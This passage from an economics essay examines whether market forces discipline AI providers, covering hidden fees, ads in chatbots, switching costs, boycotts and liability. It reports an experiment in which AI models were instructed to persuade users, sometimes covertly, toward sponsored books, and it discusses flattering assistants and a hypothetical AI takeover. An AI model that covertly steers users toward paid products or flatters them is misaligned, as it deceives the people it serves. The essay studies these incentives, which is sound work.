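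The experiment measures what one honest seller loses while its rivals hide their fees. It doesn't show how much ticket buyers as a whole overspend, since some who saw StubHub's full prices may have bought elsewhere. It also doesn't test the curse of debiasing, which depends on informed customers avoiding the charge. Nobody could avoid StubHub's fees, which are closer to the hidden charge in the model of Heidhues and colleagues.

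Dooley concluded that the industry needed a federal rule so that no seller would lose business by being open about its fees. The government later adopted one. In May 2025, Viswanathan (2025), an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to StubHub about its compliance. The FTC sued StubHub in April 2026, alleging that the company had publicly supported the rule while privately planning to violate it (FTC, 2026). StubHub agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* to resolve the case. If the allegation is right, even a company that had asked for the rule found hidden fees hard to give up.

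### When openness pays

Hiding a charge doesn't always work. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also gave up at the end, and the two effects canceled out.

Honest sellers can also gain from disclosure if they have little to hide. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, found that online auction sellers who charged little for shipping did better when they disclosed the charge, but sellers who hid their charges earned more by raising them. This supports Shapiro's argument in the case of sellers with low shipping charges, but the others didn't have to disclose theirs.

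Firms can also stop hiding charges as customers learn about them. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer add-on fees the longer they have had their accounts. In an extended version of their model, unaware customers pay a repeated charge until they notice it. Suppose a service adds a $20 monthly charge, avoiding it costs $4 a month, half the customers are unaware of it, and everyone stays for a year.

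If unaware customers take eight months to notice the charge, they each pay $160, which funds an average discount of $80. An informed customer spends $48 to avoid the charge, so she still prefers the firm that hides it. If unaware customers notice after three months, the discount is only $30, and she would be $18 better off with an honest firm. Faster learning therefore helps the honest firm as well as the customers who learn.

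Reviews and consumer magazines can speed this up, but Gabaix and Laibson warn that nonprofit reviewers may lack money and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. New customers also keep arriving, and firms invent new charges. Experience probably helps least with things people seldom buy. *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (Foy, 2021) reports that Steven Tadelis, one of the StubHub researchers, thinks hidden fees may raise sales of cars and homes even more than sales of tickets.

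Some firms do build a business on openness. The fund company Vanguard has spent decades teaching investors about the advantages of index funds, and by 2016 seven of the ten largest mutual funds were index funds. Heidhues and colleagues explain that a firm will educate customers if it mainly sells the better product and can earn more on it than its rivals can. But Vanguard's margins were low, which limited how much it could gain from educating investors. In 1999, it managed $442 billion and spent only $8 million on advertising.

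Competition exposes hidden benefits more reliably than hidden costs. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, firms always reveal a feature that customers don't know about and would gladly pay for. But when customers overrate a product, firms have no extra reason to correct them, and unaware customers become more likely to choose the worse of two products.

Of the cases in these models, overrated quality is the most similar to an AI that optimizes the wrong measure, but none of this research examined AI services, so the comparison is untested. In both models, firms know about the hidden charge and could reveal it, whereas an AI company may not have found the fault in its own system. The hidden charge also brings in revenue that can fund a discount. If a coding agent's fault earns its maker nothing, there is no such revenue to fund a discount, so informed buyers have no reason to stay. A rival with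 a sound product should then gain by exposing the fault.

The models fit better if the fault saves the company money, as when the maker of the flattering adviser skips work on accuracy and charges less. Informed users might then choose it for the low price and check important answers elsewhere. Whether a more accurate rival could win them over would depend on how many users overlook the fault, how much it saves the company and how hard the answers are to check.

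## What changes when the users are not the paying customers?

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and companies pay to advertise to them. A free user who gets a bad answer has no payment to withhold, so market discipline depends on whether the user leaves and how much the firm loses as a result.

### Why one side often pays nothing

In a multi-sided market, one firm serves several groups and sets a price for each, as a newspaper does with readers and advertisers. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, define these as markets where the division of the total charge among the groups matters as well as its size. In an ordinary sale, it makes little difference whether the buyer or the seller pays a $1 tax, because they can adjust the price between them. Chatbot users don't bargain with advertisers, so they can't make that adjustment. If the firm moves $1 of its charges from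 advertisers to users, some users leave, and the advertising space loses value.

*The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* explains that a firm may earn most by charging one group less than it costs to serve, or even by paying that group to join. Suppose a free assistant has 1,000 users, each user costs $1 a month to serve, and advertisers pay $3 a month per user. The firm earns $2,000 a month. If it charged users $1 a month and 400 left, it would earn $3 on each of the other 600, or $1,800 a month.

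Such lopsided prices can be good for everyone. *Jean Tirole and Platform Markets* (2014) gives the example of a shopping mall that charges its largest store little or no rent because that store brings customers to the others. The economist Mark Armstrong studied markets where each user picks one platform while advertisers buy space on all of them. Platforms in these markets compete hard for users and spend much of their advertising revenue on attracting them.

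### When advertisers outweigh users

The firm's profit depends on what it can collect from each group, so the firm weighs each group's interests by the money at stake. It loses no money when a free user is annoyed unless that user leaves or uses the service less.

Suppose the firm could make its assistant favor advertisers' products in its answers. Advertisers would pay 60 cents more per user, the full value of the change to them, and each user would lose $1 a month through worse purchases. If there is no good alternative and only 20 of the 1,000 users leave, the other 980 bring in $2.60 each, and profit rises from $2,000 to $2,548. The firm makes the change because it gains $548, even though the remaining users lose $980.

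If users paid a fee and understood the change, the firm would have to cut the fee by $1 to keep them as satisfied as before, so it wouldn't make the change for a gain of 60 cents.

Rivalry for users can have the same effect. If an equally good assistant is available and 300 users switch to it, profit falls to $1,820, so the firm leaves its answers alone. In general, let *m* be the profit per user before the change and *g* the extra income per user. The change pays if the share of users who leave is less than

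*g*/(*m* + *g*).

Suppose a firm earns $2 a month from each of 1,000 users, and a change raises that to $2.60 but drives some users away. The firm comes out ahead unless it loses more than 0.6/2.6, or about 23 percent, of its users. If each user were worth $10 a month before the same 60-cent gain, the limit would be under 6 percent, so a firm with more valuable users has more reason to be careful. But if only a tenth of the 1,000 users notice the change and all of them leave, the firm still earns $2,340 a month, up from $2,000.

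### Advertising in AI assistants

In February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, according to CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026). By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to Bloomberg, as cited in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Counting people with business accounts in both months, the paying share rose from about 7 percent to about 8 percent.

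OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults see them on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. It also promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that advertisers can't read conversations.

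By the end of August, OpenAI's ad business was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of the company's total, and roughly 26 percent of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

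Since May 2025, Google has shown ads in AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. It labels them "Sponsored", but places some of them closer to the answer than ChatGPT does. vc.ru's *Google начала тестировать рекламу в ИИ-режиме в поиске* describes a test in which a list of recommended language apps included Duolingo as a sponsored entry. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* reports Google's claim that people click on sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as on unsponsored ones. Either the ads are relevant or people largely ignore the label.

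Google has also changed its policy on personal data. In March 2026, AI Mode showed no ads to people who had connected it to their personal apps. Google said this wasn't changing "right now" but that it expected ads eventually. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that Google has since begun testing ads for these users. It won't base ads directly on their Gmail or photos, but it may use summaries and inferences drawn from their apps. Google didn't break a promise, but it did have a financial reason to act. In Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*, Google's chief business officer acknowledges that AI Mode had been earning less and says the company is extending ads to more users and searches.

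The head of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put ads in its separate chatbot, Gemini. Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude and made OpenAI's decision to run them a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Such rivalry for users could limit a firm's concessions to advertisers.

A company can also take a commission when its assistant completes a sale. OpenAI let people buy products inside ChatGPT from September 2025 but shelved the feature after six months, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports.

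OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers the most obvious abuse, in which an advertiser buys a recommendation, but it is harder to apply to how the company trains and selects its models. An ad-funded company earns more when people talk to the assistant longer or talk about shopping more often. It could favor a model that encourages this even if no advertiser influenced any answer. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, but it has to measure helpfulness with proxies such as ratings, which can reward flattery.

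### Do users notice sponsored answers?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The search page and one version of the chatbot listed those books first without promoting them in words. In three other versions, the researchers told the AI to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

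The last column of the table is a detection score. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. For the others, the score is the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
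| Persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion that the AI tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Warning people and labeling the sponsored books reduced how often the AI got people to choose one by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI raised doubts about the other books or described them blandly, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't correct a bland description of a better one.

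The experiment is more reassuring about ads that stay outside the answer. The two versions without persuasion gave similar results, so the promise to keep answers independent probably protects users much more than the label does. But an advertiser who pays for each sale would gain more than twice as much from persuasion as from a place at the top of the list, which gives the company that made the promise a financial reason to weaken it. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily audit an assistant without seeing its instructions and logs.

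When the AI hid its persuasion, only 14.6 percent of participants reported any bias. If the assistant in the earlier example had lost the same share of its users, favoring advertisers would still have been profitable.

It is less clear that the readers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of popular titles, so they were no worse than the other titles. When participants could exchange their book for $1, those the AI had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 in the search group. Choosing a loan or a medicine would be a harder test. People who used the same assistant for months might also become more suspicious or more trusting.

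Earlier studies also found that people often miss advertising that blends in. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 67 to 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands in a chatbot's responses, depending on the version, but fewer recognized them as advertising. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9 percent recognized ads written to look like news articles. Those who recognized the ads trusted the publisher less.

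People also say they dislike ads in AI responses. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which 65 percent called such ads unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. But the survey was tiny, and ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of users since its ads began. Either people mind the actual ads less than they expected, or they find the service worth using despite them.

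### Using a product you wish nobody had

People's choice to use a free service doesn't prove that it makes them better off. In a product-market trap, people use something because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether TikTok and Instagram make their users better off.

The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked the same question, assuming that other participating students at their university had also been offered money to stop. Finally, they asked whether users would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. The students' choices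 could have real financial consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to stop alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are also paid to stop | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to stop | $24 | $6 |

The first row shows the usual measure of a product's value to a user, and by that measure both apps are very valuable. But this measure compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it. Quitting alone would make that user another $55 worse off, for a total loss of $79. Staying on TikTok is therefore sensible for each user, even though the average user would be better off if it didn't exist.

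Users disagreed a lot about the apps, which averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to stop using the app, so many others still valued it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trapped users' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40 percent of those on TikTok and 76 percent of those on Instagram.

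The sample included only students, so it wasn't typical of all users. Of those who started the surveys, 57 percent for TikTok and 46 percent for Instagram agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45 percent. But those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so doubts about whether it would happen don't explain the result.

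Competition can't easily free people from such a trap. A rival can offer a student a better app, but it can't get everyone else on campus to stop using TikTok. Firms even have a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

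AI assistants may be less prone to this because most conversations with them are private, but the pressure could still come from competition at school or work. A job applicant who would rather write her own letters may use an assistant because the other applicants do. Her use would show that she benefits from it given what they do, but not that applicants as a group are better off.

### What protects free users

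Advertisers need users too, since no advertiser would pay a newspaper that had no readers (Rochet and Tirole 2007). OpenAI has especially strong reasons to protect its users' trust at present, because it would otherwise risk tens of billions of dollars in other revenue for $1 billion from ads. In March 2026, OpenAI said the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. The need to keep users' trust protects them less against influence they never notice.

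Subscriptions are another possible solution, and they show that an assistant can make money without ads. Anthropic, which keeps Claude ad-free, reported $11.6 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in June 2026, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Paying customers may also protect free users if both get answers from the same model, since a model that served advertisers would annoy subscribers too. But a company could avoid annoying subscribers by tuning the free and paid versions differently, and many people can't afford a subscription.

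For those people, an assistant with ads may be much better than none. Bursztyn and colleagues also studied map apps and found large benefits, even after counting the effects on people who don't use them. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted a world without these apps. If AI assistants are more like map apps than like TikTok, free access could benefit users far more than slightly biased product advice harms them.

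AI companies' incentives could change as advertising grows. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected ad revenue to reach $100 billion a year by the end of the decade. It also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways" in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

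## Can customers leave an AI provider that serves them badly?

A company has less reason to protect its customers' trust if they can't easily go elsewhere. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by changing supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that such costs arise when a customer has invested in one supplier and would have to repeat the investment with another.

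Some of these investments are in learning, as when an office gets used to a software package. Others are in setting up a relationship, such as a bank account. Loyalty rewards like frequent-flyer miles have a similar effect. Habit alone can also keep customers from switching. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study by the economist Matthew Shum in which households behaved as though switching breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand.

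### Low prices first, high prices later

Suppose a service costs $100 a year to supply, a customer needs it for two years, and changing supplier would cost the customer $30. In the second year, no rival can charge less than $100 without losing money, so the current supplier can charge almost $130. Firms know that each customer will bring in this extra $30, so they compete for customers by cutting the first year's price to $70. The customer pays $200 in total, the same as if switching were free.

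Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". In this simplest version, it doesn't harm the customer, even if the second price is a surprise. They argue that customers usually do worse than this, because firms concentrate on the customers they already have and don't compete hard for their rivals' customers. On balance, they expect switching costs to raise prices. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, acknowledged that there was little convincing evidence from real markets, although the results of a few laboratory experiments were consistent with this.

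Similar reasoning applies to quality. In the second year, the supplier could keep its price at $100 and let the service become worth almost $30 less to the customer. If firms planned to do this, competition might lead them to offer the customer a discount in advance. But if the service gets worse because an AI optimizes the wrong measure, nobody planned it, so the customer gets worse service without having received the discount.

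Competition for new customers can protect existing ones. A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between exploiting its existing customers and attracting new ones. An AI company that gives everyone the same model faces a similar choice about quality, since a model that annoys existing customers will also put off new ones. The protection is weaker against faults that take months to notice, because new customers don't know about them when they sign up.

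### How much harm a customer will tolerate

A business uses an AI system to process invoices, and correcting the system's mistakes costs $80,000 a year. Moving to another supplier would cost $300,000 in new software connections, testing and training. If the business expects to use the new supplier for three years, the move costs $100,000 a year, ignoring interest. Even if the new system made no mistakes, the business would save money by staying.

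In general, let *H* be the yearly harm from the current supplier and *R* the yearly harm from the best rival. If leaving costs *S* and the customer expects to stay with the rival for *n* years, leaving is worthwhile only if

*H* − *R* > *S*/*n*.

A household has a much lower threshold for switching. If moving to a new assistant takes an afternoon that someone values at $60, that cost spread over three years is $20 a year.

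Rapid progress in AI can produce better rivals, which lowers *R*. But if progress leads a business to expect to replace its system again next year, the business has only one year to recover the $300,000, so it would put up with much more harm before switching. Customers can also count only the harm they know about. If the faulty system costs a business $120,000 a year and the business has found only $30,000 of it, the business will stay even if a perfect alternative is on sale.

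### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. The effect is direct for a phone network, because each new user is someone else to call, and indirect for a computer system, because more users attract developers who write software for it. A market for such products can tip, meaning one firm takes nearly all of it because people expect that firm to win.

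The winner may then have little need to offer good quality. Klemperer gives the example of Microsoft. If everyone believes Microsoft could win back the market after any setback, each buyer is rational to choose Microsoft, even if the company never produces the better product it could.

Direct network effects seem weak for AI assistants, since a private conversation doesn't improve when strangers have similar ones. Indirect effects are more plausible, because developers have the most to gain from connecting their apps to the most popular assistant. So far, these effects haven't been strong enough to give one company the whole market.

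### ChatGPT's falling share

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated in June 2026 that ChatGPT's share of the worldwide market for AI assistants had fallen below half for the first time. Its share was 46.4 percent at the end of May, compared with 27.7 for Google's Gemini and 10.3 for Anthropic's Claude, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (The Indian Express, 2026). ChatGPT's lead had shrunk earlier in the United States, where its share of the mobile app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026).

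These figures show that people are willing to use other assistants, but not that they have left ChatGPT. Sensor Tower's shares closely match each assistant's number of monthly users (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude), so someone who uses two assistants probably counts twice. When a ChatGPT user also starts using Gemini, ChatGPT's share falls even though that person still uses it. Alberto reports that about 20 percent of chatbot users now have several of these apps, up from 5 percent in late 2023.

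People may also switch assistants for reasons other than how well the assistants serve them. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026) reports that Sensor Tower attributes Gemini's growth largely to its inclusion in Google's other products.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The clearest case of people leaving an AI company in large numbers is the QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI, which began in January 2026. According to an opinion piece in Mint (2026), it started mainly over the political affiliations and campaign funding of OpenAI's executives. It grew quickly after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in February. Anthropic had asked the department for legal guarantees that it wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours.

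Alberto reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app then rose by 295 percent, while downloads fell by 13 percent. Downloads of Claude quadrupled in ten days, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

The organizers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this number included people who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media.

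The boycott probably cost OpenAI little money. Alberto imagines that 10 million users leave, far more than the 2.5 million participants the organizers claimed, and that 5 percent of them had been paying. OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth about $120 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. Even if all 2.5 million claimed participants had canceled $20-a-month subscriptions, the loss would have been $600 million a year, or 2 percent. ChatGPT kept growing, to more than 1.2 billion weekly users later in the year.

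A boycott can also do damage that this calculation doesn't include, such as making hiring harder or introducing customers to a rival they hadn't heard of. The number of paying Claude subscribers had already more than doubled that year by early March, although the boycott accounts for only part of the increase.

The boycott is good evidence that customers can easily leave an AI provider. But they were objecting to a contract they had read about in the news, not to ChatGPT's answers. They knew what OpenAI had done, when, and which competitor had refused. Users of the flattering adviser would have no such information. A company could therefore lose many customers over its politics but hardly any over a fault that harms them every day.

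### What keeps a household with one assistant

An assistant that has stored facts about a person's health, work and family can give more useful answers than one without them. The person has to provide these facts again after changing assistants, so switching becomes harder as the assistant becomes more useful. A company that deleted the stored facts to make leaving easier would not be helping its users, because they would lose the more useful answers.

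Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another supplier, can make switching easier. ChatGPT has a built-in export function, and KTVU reports that analysts advised people joining the boycott to save their conversations before deleting their history. But old conversations are only part of what someone would want to move. The new assistant has to be able to read the exported file and work out which details still matter, and the user may have to reconnect their email and calendars.

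People can also become attached to an assistant. Farrell and Klemperer mention psychological research that found people come to prefer products they have already chosen. Attachment may be most of what a user would lose by leaving a companion chatbot.

Most households can easily leave an AI provider. Several companies offer free versions, so a person can try a second assistant for a month while keeping the first, ask both the same questions, and look into any disagreement. Households usually find it harder to notice the harm than to leave.

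### How businesses switch between models

A business that has built an AI model into its operations has more to redo if it switches providers. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, may have instructions written for that model, software connected to it, employees trained to check its typical mistakes and a contract with a year left to run. Changing the model means testing the whole process again. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence of similar ties to mainframe suppliers. In the 1970s, American government agencies tended to buy their next mainframe from the company that had supplied the last one, and other reasons to prefer that company didn't fully explain the pattern.

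Business customers move their spending between AI companies. Alberto reports that Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Because the market was growing very fast over this period, much of the change could have come from new spending rather than from customers leaving OpenAI.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how businesses choose models, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually kept its position for only a few months. None of the ten leading models at the end of 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point during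 the year.

Customers who switch models sometimes stay with the same provider. When Anthropic released a new version in its Sonnet series, the new model mostly took usage from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. If Anthropic trains both versions toward the same score, customers who upgrade may find the same fault in the new one.

The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, had earlier found that many apps use several models at once. But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models still sent more than 90 percent of their requests to one, and they think these firms were mostly experimenting. Experimenting could still help market discipline, since a firm that has tested a second model knows what it would gain by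 switching.

Customers also respond less to price than one might expect if switching were free. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, but they account for less than 30 percent of usage on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models have advantages the tests don't measure. Switching costs may be another reason. Although different companies often serve the same downloadable model, the researchers estimate that a company that raises its price by 10 percent soon loses only slightly more than 10 percent of its usage. They say they can't fully separate the effect of price from other influences.

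OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put its share of the market for running AI models at just under 1 percent. OpenRouter also exists partly to make switching easier, so its customers probably switch more than businesses that connect directly to one supplier. If marketplaces like this spread, or if AI agents handle the switching, leaving a provider could become easier for everyone.

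### When the supplier leaves the customer

Businesses also risk being cut off by a supplier. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, offered its users a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Later that month, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk's businesses had broken its terms before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to them. The contract let OpenAI withdraw within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

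The developers who used Cursor had done nothing wrong and had no part in the contract. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), they could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts. They could also switch to another model, such as Grok 4.5, which Cursor had developed with SpaceX's AI business.

Under European Union rules, cloud customers can leave a provider with two months' notice and move their data and software within 30 days. From January 2027, the provider can't charge them for the move. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover access to AI models, and that they help customers who want to leave but not those whose provider withdraws.

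OpenAI never carried out its threat. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on December 2 announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and access to OpenAI's most advanced ones. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind, and mentions speculation that the company wanted the revenue before going public.

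If that speculation is right, commercial pressure worked in the developers' favor. But the dispute also gave businesses a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which would make it easier to leave the first over a fault. A business with only one supplier has less leverage when it complains, because it may be the more dependent of the two.

### When every supplier has the same fault

In the invoice example, the business gains *H* − *R* a year by leaving. If the best rival has the same fault, *H* and *R* are equal, so the business would gain nothing by leaving even if switching were free. This applies to biases that many models share, such as the tendency to flatter.

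Suppliers can share a fault without customers realizing it. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies serve some downloadable models. A customer who moves between these companies may get a lower price or faster answers, but still gets the same model. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, and the small model may copy the larger one's faults.

When providers share a fault, customers can also leave without reducing any company's revenue. Suppose three assistants flatter their users equally, and each has 1,000 subscribers. Every year, 100 people get tired of each assistant and split evenly between the other two. Each company loses 100 subscribers and gains 100, so its revenue doesn't change, and its managers see no sign that anything is wrong. Hirschman recognized that competing firms in ordinary markets can exchange dissatisfied customers in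 this way. He thought those customers might have achieved more by staying to complain, since the company would at least have learned what bothered them.

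## Who pays when the harm falls on outsiders, and do rivals race past caution?

Even when customers can easily leave an AI provider, they have no reason to if the AI works well for them and harms somebody else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues the goals of its operator (the person or firm that runs it), from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, counting everyone it affects.

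In one example, Mark builds a system to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. He then has a reason to fix it. If he doesn't mind, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The software and the damage are the same in both cases, but in the second, market discipline affects Mark only if polarization drives away users or advertisers.

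Society doesn't want to prevent every harm to outsiders. A firm whose AI wins customers from a rival hurts the rival, and most countries allow this because consumers gain. Korinek and Balwit want the benefits and harms to everyone to be counted, even if some harm remains. They accept that consumers sometimes press companies to behave well, but think this pressure isn't enough. An AI's operator may not know about a harm and may have little incentive to find out, so Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments like those governments require for highways and pipelines.

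### Taxes and bargains

Suppose a shop's AI sales agent emails 100,000 strangers a month, which earns the shop $500. Each stranger loses a few seconds, worth one cent, so together they lose $1,000. If the agent emailed only the 10,000 people most likely to be interested, the shop would earn $200 and the strangers would lose $100. Only the small campaign does more good than harm, but the shop chooses the large one because it earns $300 more. A software company that sold only agents limited to the small campaign would lose this customer.

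In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities according to the harm they do. A tax of one cent per email would turn the shop's $500 profit on the large campaign into a $500 loss and leave a $100 profit on the small one. The shop would switch to the small campaign without anyone telling it how to advertise. But the government has to know who sends the emails, how many they send and how much harm each email does. Korinek and Balwit favor taxes where a ban would go too far, as with some tracking of individuals, and point out that the revenue can go to the people harmed.

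Ronald Coase showed in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could solve the problem themselves if their rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing. If the strangers had a right to be left alone, the shop would have to buy their permission, and the large campaign wouldn't earn enough to pay for it. If the shop had a right to send emails, the strangers could pay it a little over $300 to choose the small campaign, which would save them $900. In practice, each stranger has less than a cent at stake, and organizing 100,000 of them would cost far more than they could save.

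The noisy bakery in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* could compensate nearby residents with free bread, but pollution that affects the whole world involves too many people for such a bargain. A comment on that essay applies Coase's conditions for bargaining to an AI catastrophe. People would have to know which systems are dangerous and have property rights that survive the disaster. Those rights depend on a government to enforce them, and an AI that took over could remove the government.

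### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Courts can partly substitute for a tax by making firms pay damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied what happens when a firm doesn't own enough to pay them.

Suppose a firm worth $800 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $8 billion because they can lose only the value of the firm. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the owners.

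The owners have even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Halving the harm to $2.5 trillion would save other people $25 billion on average, but the owners would gain nothing because the firm would go bankrupt either way.

The example is invented, but $800 billion is a realistic value for a leading AI company. Investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion when it lists its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

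A tax could avoid the problem, because the government could charge the $50 billion in advance, while the firm still had money. But to set the tax, the government would have to know that the chance was 1 percent and not 0.01 or 10 percent, and nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. Compulsory insurance would also make firms pay in advance, but insurers would face the same uncertainty and would need enough capital to cover the loss.

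### Liability and insurance in 2026

Specialist insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* say the largest AI companies could owe tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. These insurers have policies to sell, so their estimate may be high. But AI companies do seem more legally exposed than earlier internet companies were. A 1996 American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may protect AI companies less because their systems help create the content.

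Insurance covers very little of this. Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, one hundred-thousandth of the $5 trillion in the example above. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

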